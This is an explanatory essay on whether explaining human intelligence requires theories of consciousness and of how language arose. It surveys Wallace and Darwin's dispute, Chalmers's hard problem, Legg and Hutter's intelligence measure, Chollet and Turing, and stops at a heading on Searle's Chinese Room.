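# Does a scientific theory of intelligence need a theory of consciousness and of the origin of language?

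## What does the argument claim?

The dependence argument concerns what a scientific theory of human intelligence would have to contain. It begins from the claim that people think as well as they do because they are conscious and have language. If that is right, and nobody can yet explain consciousness or the origin of language, then nobody can yet explain human intelligence either, and it becomes unclear what supports predictions that artificial intelligence (AI) will overtake humans. The name is a convenient label for a series of steps that come from philosophers, physicists, biologists and AI researchers, who mostly had other purposes. None of the writers discussed below takes every step.

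### The terms

Intelligence here means the ability to solve problems and reach goals across many kinds of situation, including new ones. A traveller who misses the last train and finds another way home through a strange town is using it. A pocket calculator does arithmetic reliably but can't solve a problem like the traveller's. Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence* defines intelligence similarly, as versatility in solving novel problems. In *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*, Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) use a definition from the AI researcher François Chollet that is based on learning. If two agents reach the same level at an unfamiliar task, the one that needed less practice, prior knowledge and built-in advantage is more intelligent. Other researchers have defined intelligence mathematically.

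"Consciousness" is harder to define. The philosopher Ned Block (1994), in *On a Confusion About a Function of Consciousness*, called it a mongrel concept and distinguished two of its meanings. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. There is something it is like to be in a phenomenally conscious state, such as having a toothache or smelling mothballs. *Concepts of Consciousness*, an abridged version of the same article, also includes thoughts, wants and emotions. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action. Someone who knows that her keys are on the kitchen table can say so, infer that she must have come in by the back door, and walk over and pick them up. Experience and access usually occur together in daily life. For example, a person who bites into a lemon tastes the sourness and can also remark on it.

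Explaining access is a different job from explaining experience. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) separates the "easy" problems of consciousness from the "hard" one. The easy problems concern what a system does, such as how it brings information together, how it reports its own states, and how waking differs from sleep. Scientists solve these by specifying a mechanism that performs the function, and Chalmers expected them to succeed within a century or two. The hard problem is why any physical process comes with experience at all. When a driver stops at a red light, neuroscientists might one day be able to trace every link from the light on the retina to the foot on the brake. On Chalmers's view, they would still not have explained why the driver sees a vivid red instead of processing the signal without any experience.

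Language is narrower than communication, which includes a dog scratching at the door and a baby crying. A language is a system of learned symbols and rules for combining them into an unlimited number of meaningful expressions. A five-year-old can say, "The dog will want to go out again after supper unless somebody walks it first," and quite possibly no one has said exactly that before. The question of how language arose is about how this ability evolved in human ancestors, not how a child learns Turkish or how Latin became French.

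Materialism, or physicalism, is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical or wholly fixed by the physical. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a study of how to assess consciousness in AI, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) call it probably the dominant view today. They say more exactly that, on this view, there can be no mental change without a physical change. For a materialist, the state of the brain after a cup of coffee fixes how alert the drinker feels. A dualist, who believes in a non-physical mind, can agree that coffee makes people alert but thinks the alertness is something more than the chemistry. In the argument, "materialist science" means research that explains things by physical causes alone. A scientist can practise it without holding any view about what ultimately exists.

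Functionalism holds that a state is a pain or a belief because of its role, meaning what causes it, what it leads to and how it interacts with other states. Chandaria and colleagues use the example of a heart, which is anything that pumps the blood, whether it consists of muscle, plastic or titanium. If minds are like that, a machine might have one. But whether a computer could have one depends on a narrower view, computational functionalism, which holds that the relevant roles are steps in information processing. A functionalist can reject that restriction and hold, for instance, that nothing counts as pain unless it acts on hormones and survival instincts. A materialist can also reject functionalism and hold that a mind requires living tissue, so materialism alone does not settle whether a machine could have a mind.

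### Three things a theory of intelligence might explain

A "theory of intelligence" can mean a theory of what intelligence is, how it works, or how it evolved. The phrase "theory of eyesight" is ambiguous in the same way. People could say roughly what sight is (picking up information about one's surroundings from light) long before anyone understood the retina.

An account of what intelligence is supplies a definition or measure, which should apply equally to a crow, a person and a computer program. Juliani and colleagues adopt a definition that mentions neither consciousness nor language, and they regard this as an advantage. Under this definition, speech and tool use are skills that a creature may learn quickly or slowly. For example, chimpanzees can learn some sign language, but much more slowly than humans, so by this definition they are less intelligent in that domain.

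An account of how the human brain produces intelligence identifies the mechanisms involved. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed one candidate, an architecture called the global workspace. In this architecture, many specialised processes run side by side, and the brain broadcasts selected information to all of them at once, so that what a person sees can guide speech, memory and planning together.

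An account of how intelligence evolved has to identify what human ancestors could already do and what changed, and explain why the change lasted. Scientific American links language, foresight and other hallmarks of intelligence through an underlying facility for planning rapid, novel movements. This is a claim about the brain. It would also be the start of an evolutionary theory if it included a reason why ancestors who planned such movements left more offspring.

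### The steps

The argument runs as follows.

(1) Human intelligence depends on consciousness and on language.

(2) A theory of a capacity must explain what the capacity depends on.

(3) So a theory of human intelligence needs a theory of consciousness and a theory of how language arose.

(4) Materialist science has not supplied these theories. In a stronger version, it cannot supply them.

(5a) Without such a theory, expectations of superhuman AI have no foundation.

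(5b) Alternatively, such a theory would reveal a limit that AI cannot pass.

Superhuman AI here means systems that exceed the best humans in nearly all fields. It doesn't include chess programs, which have exceeded them for decades but in only one field.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose defends the part of step 1 about consciousness. In a Milan debate recorded in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Natural Intelligence* (Penrose, Severino and colleagues, 2022), he argued that the word "intelligence" implies understanding and that understanding requires some awareness. On the part about language, James Miles (2024), in *We’re as Smart as the Universe Gets*, credits language with raising human intelligence well above the range of other primates. A person can accept either claim without the other. Penrose, for example, thinks that dogs, elephants and mice are conscious, although they have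 no language.

Step 1 also does not specify which kind of consciousness intelligence depends on. Juliani and colleagues examined three theories of what consciousness does and found that each links consciousness to some aspect of general intelligence, but they limit this link to access consciousness. Block warned against treating conclusions about access as conclusions about experience. His example was blindsight, a condition that follows damage to the primary visual cortex. Patients say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet some can guess reliably whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. They cannot use the information in reasoning or deliberate action. Several writers had concluded that experience must make information usable. Block replied that these patients lack both experience and access, so the case does not show that experience is what makes information usable.

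"Depends" is also ambiguous. It might mean that no being could be intelligent without consciousness, or only that human intelligence happens to rely on it. Chandaria and colleagues hold that intelligence and consciousness are independent in principle, though they seem to occur together across the animal kingdom.

None of these writers argues for step 2 as a general principle, but the argument needs it to get from a fact about people to a requirement on theories. The question is how much a theory must then explain. A theory of how a car engine works has to explain combustion, but it can presumably leave out how the oil got into the ground, even though there would be no petrol without oil. Intelligence might depend on consciousness and language in the way an engine depends on combustion, or in the way it depends on the formation of oil.

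If the claims about dependence and explanation both hold, step 3 follows and needs no separate defense. But it raises the question of which theory of intelligence the argument concerns. Consciousness is a feature of living people and bears most directly on how the brain produces intelligence, while the origin of language is an event in prehistory and bears more on how intelligence evolved. It is a separate question whether a definition of intelligence needs either.

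Writers disagree about whether step 4 should say "has not" or "cannot". Penrose (1996), in *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients*, places consciousness beyond currently known physics but within physics. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *Roger Penrose on Why Consciousness Does Not Compute*, he says that accommodating it will take "a major revolution in our understanding of the physical world". Chalmers goes further, arguing that methods that explain functions will not explain experience, however complete they become, and that a naturalistic theory of consciousness will need new kinds of principles. He does not extend this argument to language, which he lists with learning, memory and perception among the things that cognitive science explains by finding mechanisms. Alfred Russel Wallace, who arrived at natural selection independently of Darwin, came to think that it could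 not account for the human mind. Anyone who asserts step 4 therefore has to say whether the failure is temporary or permanent, and whether it covers language as well as consciousness.

### Two different conclusions about AI

Step 5a is a claim about what anyone has grounds to believe, while 5b is about what machines can do. The two are easy to confuse because both are unwelcome to anyone who expects machines to surpass people.

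Two pilots are asked whether a large ship can enter a harbour whose depth nobody has measured. The first says that nobody has grounds to promise it can. The second says that measurements would show a sandbar blocking the way. If the ship sails in safely the next morning, the second pilot was wrong, but the first was still right, because nobody had grounds for the promise when it was asked for.

The same holds for AI. If engineers with no theory of intelligence built a system that surpassed the best humans in nearly every field, that would refute the claim of a ceiling. It would not by itself refute the claim that earlier expectations had no foundation, since people can guess right for poor reasons. A reliable way of forecasting AI progress without any theory of consciousness or language would give expectations a foundation, but a ceiling would still be possible, because progress can be predictable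 until it stops.

If the lack of a theory undermines confidence that machines will pass the human level, it equally undermines confidence that they will not. Someone who says that nobody has the theory, but that it would reveal a limit, needs an independent reason to expect that limit.

Few writers reach either conclusion without qualification, and none of those discussed here defends 5a as it stands. *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2022) is nearer to 5b, because its "never" is a claim about what machines can do, not just about missing foundations. Penrose also argues for a limit, though a narrower one. Gödel's theorem shows that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truth unprovable, and Penrose infers from this that conscious understanding is not computation. He therefore expects computers to remain without real understanding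 and sees no danger of their taking over the world. But according to the introduction to the Milan debate by Penrose and colleagues, he also raised the possibility of a conscious, and so intelligent, device that works on different physical principles, so his limit applies to one kind of machine and might not apply to all artificial intelligence.

Miles also argues for a ceiling, but his is a limit on what natural selection can produce, and he does not say that AI must stop there. His argument raises the question in 5b of whether a limit on evolved minds would also apply to built ones. Question 5a is more practical. It is whether people can build a capable machine, or predict what it will do, before they understand their own intelligence.

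## Why did Wallace think natural selection could not explain the human mind?

Some scientists have long claimed that materialist science cannot explain the human mind (step 4 of the argument). Alfred Russel Wallace made this claim in 1869, eleven years after he and Darwin jointly announced the theory of natural selection. According to that theory, the members of a species differ slightly, and heritable differences that help them survive and breed become more common over the generations. Wallace was sure that humans descended from apelike ancestors, but he doubted that natural selection alone had produced the human mind.

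Wallace first argued that natural selection could not explain the human mind at the end of a review of two geology books by Charles Lyell. He defended Darwin's theory in the review, but in the last few pages he wrote that neither natural selection nor any wider theory of evolution could account for conscious life, that the moral and higher intellectual nature of humans was almost as hard to account for, and that a higher intelligence had probably guided human evolution. A year later he expanded those pages into an essay, *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870).

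### A brain ahead of its use

Wallace read Darwin's theory strictly. He argued that selection can improve an animal only as far as it needs to survive among its competitors, because further improvement makes no difference to which animals survive. He concluded that selection did not produce any feature that was harmful or useless when it first appeared, or much more developed than its use required. If such a feature later became essential, he thought the best explanation was a mind that had foreseen the need, as a breeder foresees the cow he wants.

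He then applied the test to the brain. He gave average skull capacities of 94 cubic inches for northern Europeans, 91 for the Inuit and 77 for the San of southern Africa. A gorilla, though heavier than a man, had about 30. The few prehistoric skulls then known were not much smaller than modern ones. Like most Victorians, Wallace ranked peoples from "savage" to "civilised", and he claimed that hunter-gatherers needed little more thought in their daily lives than wolves or elephants did. Some of them, he said, could count only to three or five. He put the gap in ability between such a person and a good mathematician at more than a thousand to one, though their brains might differ in size by no more than six to five.

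Wallace concluded that people who had never done mathematics had brains that could learn it, so the ability must have existed before anyone used it. He argued that selection should have given early humans a brain slightly better than a gorilla's, but they had one nearly as good as a philosopher's.

Wallace was right, and ahead of his time, in seeing that people have mental abilities their ancestors never used. Children from any society can learn algebra if someone teaches them, even though their ancestors had no algebra. But he was wrong that hunter-gatherers hardly needed to think, and his own evidence counts against it. To show that selection could not explain the moral sense, he described a group of Santal prisoners in India whose captors had let them out on parole to work for wages. When cholera broke out, two hundred of them walked thirty miles back to prison with their earnings rather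 than break their word. Keeping a promise in those circumstances takes much more thinking than an elephant does.

Wallace's argument about bare skin in the same essay shows a weakness in his method. He was as sure of it as he was of his argument about the brain. He noticed that people who wore little else often covered their backs against the rain, and inferred that hair there would have been useful, so selection could not have removed it. Many biologists now think that bare skin helped early humans cool themselves by sweating. Wallace had not thought of that use, and he took his failure to find one as proof that there was none.

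### Consciousness and matter

His objection about consciousness was that he could find no connection between matter and feeling, a different problem from finding no use for mathematics. Wallace quoted the physicist John Tyndall, who had told a scientific meeting in 1868 that a person who could see every molecule in the brain, and match each movement to a thought, would be no closer to knowing why the two go together.

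Wallace went further than Tyndall and argued that if one molecule has no experience, a thousand molecules have none either, because a whole cannot have what all of its parts lack. He concluded that either all matter is conscious, or consciousness is distinct from matter and conscious beings exist independently of matter. Finally, he suggested that matter is only force, that all force may be will, and that the universe may be the will of one or more higher intelligences.

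The premise about wholes and parts is false as a general rule. A glass of water is liquid, although no single molecule in it is. But physicists can show how liquidity follows from the way the molecules attract and slide past each other, and Wallace wanted the same for consciousness. He asked for someone to state the properties of matter and show from them that a certain arrangement of it must be conscious. Nobody could do so in 1870, and Chalmers's hard problem is a modern form of the same demand. Finding a use for consciousness could explain why conscious animals left more offspring, but not how molecules give rise to a feeling.

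One of Wallace's opponents, the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, was Darwin's best-known public defender. In an 1866 physiology textbook, he wrote that the way irritating nervous tissue produces consciousness was as unaccountable as the genie's appearance when Aladdin rubs his lamp. He also held that thoughts express molecular changes in living matter, and Wallace complained that he could find nothing in Huxley's writings to show how the molecules produced the thoughts. Huxley's two statements are compatible, since a doctor can know that aspirin relieves headaches without knowing how. Huxley accepted that thought depends on the brain and left open how (he later argued that consciousness has no effect on behaviour), while Wallace treated the missing explanation as evidence of a cause outside matter.

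### Three new causes

In *Darwinism* (1889), a book that otherwise defends natural selection, Wallace made these objections part of a broader argument. He argued that some new cause must have entered the history of life three times: when the first living cell appeared, when some living things became conscious, and when humans acquired their highest faculties, including mathematics, music, art and philosophy. He attributed all three changes to a world of spirit.

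Wallace argued that even a smooth series from ape to human would not show that one cause had been at work throughout, because a new cause can begin gradually. He gave an example from geology. Geologists had once explained the shape of the land by rain, rivers, waves and the slow rise and fall of the ground, but then they discovered that glaciers had carved part of it. Glaciation was a new cause, even though the cold had come on gradually.

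This argument is logically sound, and it is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks that traces of reason in animals are enough to prove that selection produced human reason. But geologists had positive evidence for ice, which leaves scratched rocks and ridges of rubble that rivers do not. Wallace had no comparable evidence of spirit, only features that he thought selection could not explain.

Wallace's argument about the first of his three occasions, the origin of life, is also much weaker now. Biologists explain growth, heredity and reproduction by chemistry, without any special power of life, although they do not yet know how the first cells formed. This is a reason to be cautious about claiming that matter could never do something. It does not settle whether matter can produce consciousness, because growth and reproduction are functions and the hard problem is not about explaining functions.

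Wallace added a statistical argument in 1889. He reasoned that traits that matter for survival should be present in everyone and vary little, because selection removes the individuals who fall short. He estimated that such traits vary by about a fifth around the average. But two schoolmasters told him that fewer than one boy in a hundred had a real gift for mathematics, and he thought the best mathematicians exceeded ordinary people a hundredfold or more. He inferred that selection had not produced mathematical talent.

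Those figures compare what people achieve after very different amounts of interest and practice, so they are weak evidence about inherited ability. They also fit badly with the 1870 essay, which assumes that the ability is latent in people everywhere. Even if the figures were right, a simpler explanation would account for them equally well. If mathematical talent is a side effect of abilities that selection favoured, nothing would have kept it uniform. The German biologist August Weismann had already called talents partly a by-product of the highly developed human mind. Wallace quoted him in a footnote and replied that this hardly accounted for such peculiar faculties.

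### Darwin's reply

Darwin was worried about Wallace's 1869 review before reading it. He wrote to Wallace on 27 March 1869 that he hoped Wallace had not "murdered too completely your own & my child". After reading the review, he praised almost everything except the remarks on humans. He wrote on 14 April that he differed "grievously" from Wallace about humans, saw no need for an additional cause, and would have guessed that somebody else had written those remarks. On 22 January 1870, Wallace wrote that his next book would contain his "heterodox opinions as to Man". Darwin replied on 26 January that he groaned over them, and that Wallace wrote like a naturalist who had metamorphosed backwards.

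This was harder for Darwin because he thought Wallace had already solved the problem. In an 1864 paper, Wallace had argued that intelligence, moral qualities and social instincts would have helped a community from the time they first appeared, so selection would have acted on them. Darwin reread the paper in 1870 and, in another letter that year, challenged Wallace to "upset" his own doctrine. Charles H. Smith (1992) reports in *Alfred Russel Wallace on Spiritualism, Man, and Evolution* that most scholars have concluded that Wallace simply changed his mind. Wallace had also taken up spiritualism in the mid-1860s.

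Darwin answered Wallace fully in 1871, in *The Descent of Man and Selection in Relation to Sex*. He denied that hunter-gatherers had more intelligence than they needed. He wrote that humans in the simplest societies were the most dominant animals that had ever lived and had spread more widely than any other highly organised species. They owed this to weapons, tools, traps, boats and fire, all of which took observation, memory and reasoning. Individuals with more of these abilities would have fed and defended themselves better and left more children. Darwin said he could not understand how Wallace could think that selection would have given humans minds only slightly better than an ape's.

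He also suggested that abilities with no obvious use, such as self-consciousness and abstract thought, might be incidental results of other advanced faculties. If so, there is no need to find a separate survival value for geometry. Selection could have favoured people who reasoned well about traps, and the same ability may have let them reason about triangles.

After reading an advance copy, Wallace wrote to Darwin on 27 January 1871 that he accepted every argument that humans had evolved from a lower form, but found the treatment of his "special heresy" so far "not as yet altogether convincing". He still doubted whether Darwin had accounted for every step by known laws. Darwin had not, and perhaps nobody ever will, since thoughts leave no fossils. But that is a very high standard for a historical science, since a geologist can explain a valley by erosion without accounting for every flood.

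### Language as the barrier

Wallace's 1869 review had made the same argument about speech as about the brain. He wrote that the people he regarded as least advanced could pronounce as many distinct sounds as anyone else, but that speech could hardly have helped them to survive, so their organs of speech, like their brains, were more developed than they needed. This is one of his least convincing examples, because speech would have let hunters tell each other where a lion was.

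Friedrich Max Müller, a German linguist and Oxford professor, made a stronger claim. In lectures published in 1861, he called language the "one great barrier between the brute and man" and said that natural selection would never turn animal cries into meaningful words. According to *origin language*, the Darwin Correspondence Project's guide to the Victorian debate, he was the leading advocate of the view that language had a divine origin and served as an instrument of human reason. He later argued that neither reason nor language can exist without the other. If that were true, no one could explain human thought without explaining language. This is the strongest form of the argument that a theory of intelligence needs a theory of the origin of language.

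Darwin thought that speech grew out of abilities that animals share. In his account, as the Darwin Correspondence Project describes it, early human ancestors may have used their voices much as gibbons do, to court mates and compete with rivals. Some may then have imitated a predator's growl to warn others, and the imitation became a sign for the danger. Using such signs required some mental ability, but it also stimulated the brain and made longer trains of thought possible, so language and intelligence grew together. This was a reply to both Müller and Wallace, because if language and intelligence developed by stages, neither had to be complete before the other could begin.

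Darwin had little evidence for these stages, and a growl that means "leopard" is a long way from a sentence about a leopard that somebody saw yesterday. The shortage of evidence helps explain why the Linguistic Society of Paris wrote into its statutes in 1866 that it would accept no papers on the origin of language or on the creation of a universal language. The rule applied only to the society's own proceedings, though it is sometimes presented as the moment when science gave up on the question. Müller was still lecturing against Darwin's view of language at the Royal Institution in London in 1873, and the American philologist William Dwight Whitney, who favoured a natural origin, discussed those lectures in *Darwinism and Language* (1874).

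### Old abilities, new uses

The most direct modern reply to Wallace is *The Cognitive Niche* (2010), in which the psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the premise Wallace needed most, that abstract intelligence was of no use to early humans. The title refers to a way of living that depends on knowledge. Plants and animals slowly evolve defences such as poison, speed, armour and camouflage, but humans can overcome these within a lifetime by working out how things behave. They set traps, drive game towards an ambush and remove the poison from plants. This requires understanding objects, forces, places and substances, as well as what other people know and want. People also benefit from sharing what they learn, because someone who tells a neighbour how to make a snare still knows how to make one. Pinker argues that living by knowledge, cooperation and language each made the others more valuable.

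He then explains how people who once made snares came to do science. Humans can take ideas that they use for physical and social problems and apply them to abstract subjects by analogy. English speakers do this constantly, as when they say that prices rise, that a meeting moves from Monday to Tuesday, or that one argument is stronger than another. By combining these ideas, people can think about things their ancestors never dealt with. Mathematical ability would then not need to have evolved separately.

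This is one case of a common pattern in evolution, in which a trait that arose for one purpose later serves another. Feathers probably kept some dinosaurs warm, or helped them to attract mates, before any of their descendants flew. Reading is a closer parallel to Wallace's puzzle. Writing is only a little over five thousand years old, and until recently most people's ancestors could not read, so the brain can hardly have evolved for reading. Yet most children learn to read when someone teaches them. Their brains use vision, memory and spoken language for the new task, which explains the ability without supposing that some intelligence prepared the Stone Age brain for it.

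These replies show that Wallace was wrong to infer "selection did not produce the ability" from "the ability came before this use", but they leave gaps in the explanation. Pinker shows that reasoning would have been useful, but not that selection actually favored it for that reason. He suggested looking for statistical signs of selection in the human genome, which would at least test the account. The replies also leave largely unexplained what happens in a brain when a person applies ideas about moving objects to numbers or time, and why humans do this so much more than other apes. A bird's wing is useful for little besides flying, but people can use their minds for chess, contract law and quantum mechanics. It is still fair to ask how selection for solving a limited set of practical problems produced something so general, and Wallace's recognition of this problem is the strongest part of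 his argument.

Pinker's account does not answer Wallace's argument about consciousness, because it is about what minds can do. The account would be the same if the hunters had no conscious experience.

### Who uses the argument today

People now raise Wallace's difficulty for quite different purposes. In *Why Only Us* (2016), the computer scientist Robert Berwick and the linguist Noam Chomsky use it to argue that language arose suddenly, through a small change in the brain that made possible the combining operation they call Merge. They reject the idea that language arose through a long series of small improvements in communication, but their explanation is entirely biological and requires no guiding intelligence.

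Writers at Mind Matters, a website about natural and artificial intelligence, argue for an immaterial mind. The neurosurgeon Michael Egnor, for example, holds that the brain cannot produce abstract thought. The Discovery Institute, which publishes the site, is the leading organisation behind intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause explains certain features of living things better than an undirected process such as natural selection. The institute had promoted that view for two decades before launching Mind Matters. The site's arguments could still be right, but this background is a reason to check whether each one gives positive evidence for an immaterial mind or only points to something that biologists have not yet explained.

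Wallace conceded that his own view might be mistaken. He thought the difficulties for natural selection would remain even then, and he expected the answer to be some law more fundamental than natural selection.

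## Can intelligence be explained if consciousness is not?

Step 2 of the argument is the principle that a theory of a capacity must explain whatever the capacity depends on. If the principle had no exceptions, nobody could explain anything. Digestion depends on chemistry and chemistry depends on quantum mechanics, but physiologists explain digestion without waiting for physicists to finish. So the principle must have limits, which the history of genetics can help locate.

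### Mendel without DNA

Gregor Mendel crossed pea plants that always produced round seeds with plants that always produced wrinkled ones. All the offspring were round. When he grew these seeds and let the plants fertilise themselves, they produced 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, almost exactly three to one. In 1866 he explained the ratio by supposing that each plant carries two factors for seed shape and passes on one at random, and that a single "round" factor makes a seed round. Four combinations are then equally likely, and only wrinkled with wrinkled gives a wrinkled seed.

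Mendel did not know what a factor was. Biologists did not find good evidence that genes consist of DNA until the 1940s, and they worked out its structure in 1953. By then geneticists had been using Mendel's rules for half a century. Inheritance depended on DNA all along, but any material that came in pairs, separated at random and affected the seed would have given the same three-to-one ratio.

Mendel's rules also had limits. He had found that plants pass on the factors for different traits independently, but in the early 1900s breeders found traits that tended to stay together. The American biologist Thomas Hunt Morgan and his students explained that the factors lie along chromosomes, and that two close together on the same chromosome are usually passed on together. Here the physical basis of inheritance changed the ratios, so geneticists had to include it in their theory. The rules also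 could not explain why a wrinkled pea is wrinkled. In 1990 biologists traced this to a damaged gene for an enzyme that helps make starch.

A theory can leave something it depends on unexplained if it describes what that thing contributes, and if further facts about the thing would make no difference to what the theory is meant to explain. But it can't do so if the question is how the thing makes its contribution.

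Similarly, an essay on minds and computers in The New Atlantis notes that a programmer can understand how a program sorts books by title without knowing anything about transistors, because engineers design each layer of a computer to be understood without the layers below it. The essay warns that nobody designed the brain, so anyone who thinks its layers separate as neatly has to argue for it. Genetics shows that natural systems sometimes separate into layers too, though not completely.

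### Defining intelligence without experience

Consciousness is probably easiest to leave out when defining intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) collected psychologists' definitions and summed up what they had in common as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". One of the psychologists, J. Drever, had required an intelligent animal to be aware, however dimly, of how its behaviour bears on its objective. Legg and Hutter kept the objective but did not require awareness. They thought that definitions which mention consciousness or imagination only move the problem, because those terms then need defining.

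They then expressed their summary mathematically. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, winning a dollar when it is right. If the coins are fair, the best plan is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess. The reward defines the goal, so the same framework covers coin tossing, chess and finding a way home.

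The measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after everything that has happened so far.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
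- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. It lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a very short program can print them.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means "add up", and Υ is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

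Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3. A specialist is very good in the simplest one and poor in the others, while a generalist is fairly good in all three.

| K | Weight | Specialist's score | Score × weight | Generalist's score | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.175 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.7 | 0.0875 |
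| Total | | | 0.525 | | 0.6125 |

The generalist scores higher overall, even though the specialist does better in the environment with the most weight. If the specialist excelled in the most complex environment instead, its total would fall to 0.2625. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, is in roughly this position. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple program that records which actions have led to rewards, because that program can learn a little in almost any environment.

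The weights are the most questionable part. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this use of the razor.

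The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. If another language gave the three environments complexities of 1, 4 and 5, the specialist would win by about 0.47 to 0.42. Legg and Hutter expect such differences to be small for any reasonable choice of language. No computer can calculate K in general, so any real test has to approximate it. Legg and Veness acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this makes a practical test hard to build. These are serious problems, but a mathematician could solve all of them without learning anything about consciousness.

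François Chollet's definition of intelligence, which Juliani and colleagues adopted, measures how efficiently a system learns. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill is a poor guide to intelligence because a programmer can produce almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or practice data. His full definition corrects for both and also accounts for how much new tasks differ from old ones. On this view, a trained chess program is only a product, and any intelligence belongs to the process that produced it.

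Chollet wanted a test that was fair to people and machines, so he proposed that it assume only what people seem to know from birth: basic ideas about objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and space. He excluded language and even learned symbols such as arrows. Someone who thinks intelligence depends on language could object that people might still use words silently while solving the puzzles, but that would be a problem for the test, not the definition.

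He did not claim to have found the only correct definition, and he rejected Legg and Hutter's aim of putting every possible agent on a single scale. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we ordinarily mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical concern that tests of this kind may measure a talent for one class of abstract puzzle. Neither paper objects that the definition leaves out experience.

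### What a good definition does not explain

These measures explain almost nothing about human brains. A stopwatch can show which of two runners is faster, but not how their lungs and muscles work. Legg and Hutter deliberately placed no limits on how an agent works inside, and they admitted they did not know how well a person would score. Even an exact score would not explain how a traveller thinks of another way home, or why she plans badly after a night without sleep. Explaining these things requires a theory of the mechanisms behind them, including consciousness if it is part of those mechanisms.

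Alan Turing (1950), one of the founders of computer science, faced an early version of this objection when he proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had done so.

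Turing replied that, by this standard, nobody could be sure that anyone else thinks either. In practice, people find out whether a student understands something by asking questions. He imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet, which began by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a winter's day" would do as well, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call the machine an easy contrivance if it could keep this up. He agreed that consciousness was mysterious, but wrote, "I do not think these mysteries necessarily need to be solved" before we can answer his question.

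Turing was right about his own question, which was whether a machine could do well in the imitation game. An examiner can mark a student's answers without a theory of the student's experience. But how the student's brain produced the answers is a different question, and Turing's reply does not settle it.

### Does experience have effects?

Whether or not subjective experience affects what people do, it is hard to see why a theory of intelligent behaviour would have to wait for a solution to the hard problem.

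Thomas Henry Huxley, who had compared the origin of consciousness to the appearance of Aladdin's genie, argued in 1874 that consciousness has no effects. In *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*, he described a patient who at times seemed largely cut off from his surroundings. During one of these periods, the man was writing a letter on a stack of paper while someone repeatedly pulled away the top sheet. He carried on each time, and at the end he added corrections to the blank last page where the words would have been. Huxley admitted that nobody could prove the man was unconscious, but he thought such cases made it reasonable to believe that a body can do complicated things without consciousness.

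Thomas Huxley concluded that an animal's consciousness has no more influence on its body than a steam whistle has on a locomotive. He then extended this to people, calling them "conscious automata". In his view, when someone decides to stand up, a state of the brain moves the legs, and the feeling of deciding is only a sign of that state.

If Huxley was right, a theory of how people solve problems can leave out experience, just as an engineer can explain how a locomotive moves without mentioning its whistle. Step 1 of the argument would also be false for phenomenal consciousness, because intelligence can't depend on something that has no effect on it.

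Many people find Huxley's view unbelievable. One consequence, quoted in a book in the online library CCEL, is that Newton's thoughts did not cause him to write the *Principia*. It is equally strange to suppose that pain plays no part in making people complain about it.

If experience does have effects, researchers can try to find and describe them. For example, they might find that pain makes people pull their hand away from a stove, protect the hand while it heals, and remember the stove. This would describe pain by what it contributes, as Mendel described his factors. Juliani and colleagues follow this method for access consciousness. One theory they examine, attention schema theory, holds that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention and uses it to control what it attends to. They set phenomenal consciousness aside because they think that, by definition, it has no function.

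Chandaria and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use a similar method for experience. They separate the hard problem from what they call the mapping problem, which is to find out which kinds of organisation go with which experiences. Researchers can work on the mapping problem without agreeing on why there is any experience at all. Chandaria and colleagues also go further than Legg and Hutter's 2007 paper by arguing that many features that theories link to consciousness, such as models of the world and the self and the monitoring of one's own thinking, would help a system to be generally intelligent. They describe this part of their report as speculative. If they are right, a theory of how intelligence works might also describe many of the mechanisms of consciousness, but still not explain why experience accompanies them.

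If the second alternative is right and experience itself contributes to intelligence, a theory that describes only its effects will contain a part that nobody understands. Mendel's theory also contained such a part, and biologists were right to want to know what it was. A supporter of the dependence argument can fairly say that the explanation of human intelligence would be unfinished, but that is a much weaker claim than saying there would be no explanation. How much would be missing depends on what experience contributes, which experiments could help determine by testing what people can do with information they are not conscious of.

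Philosophers have given several reasons for thinking that this is too easy.

### Searle's Chinese Room

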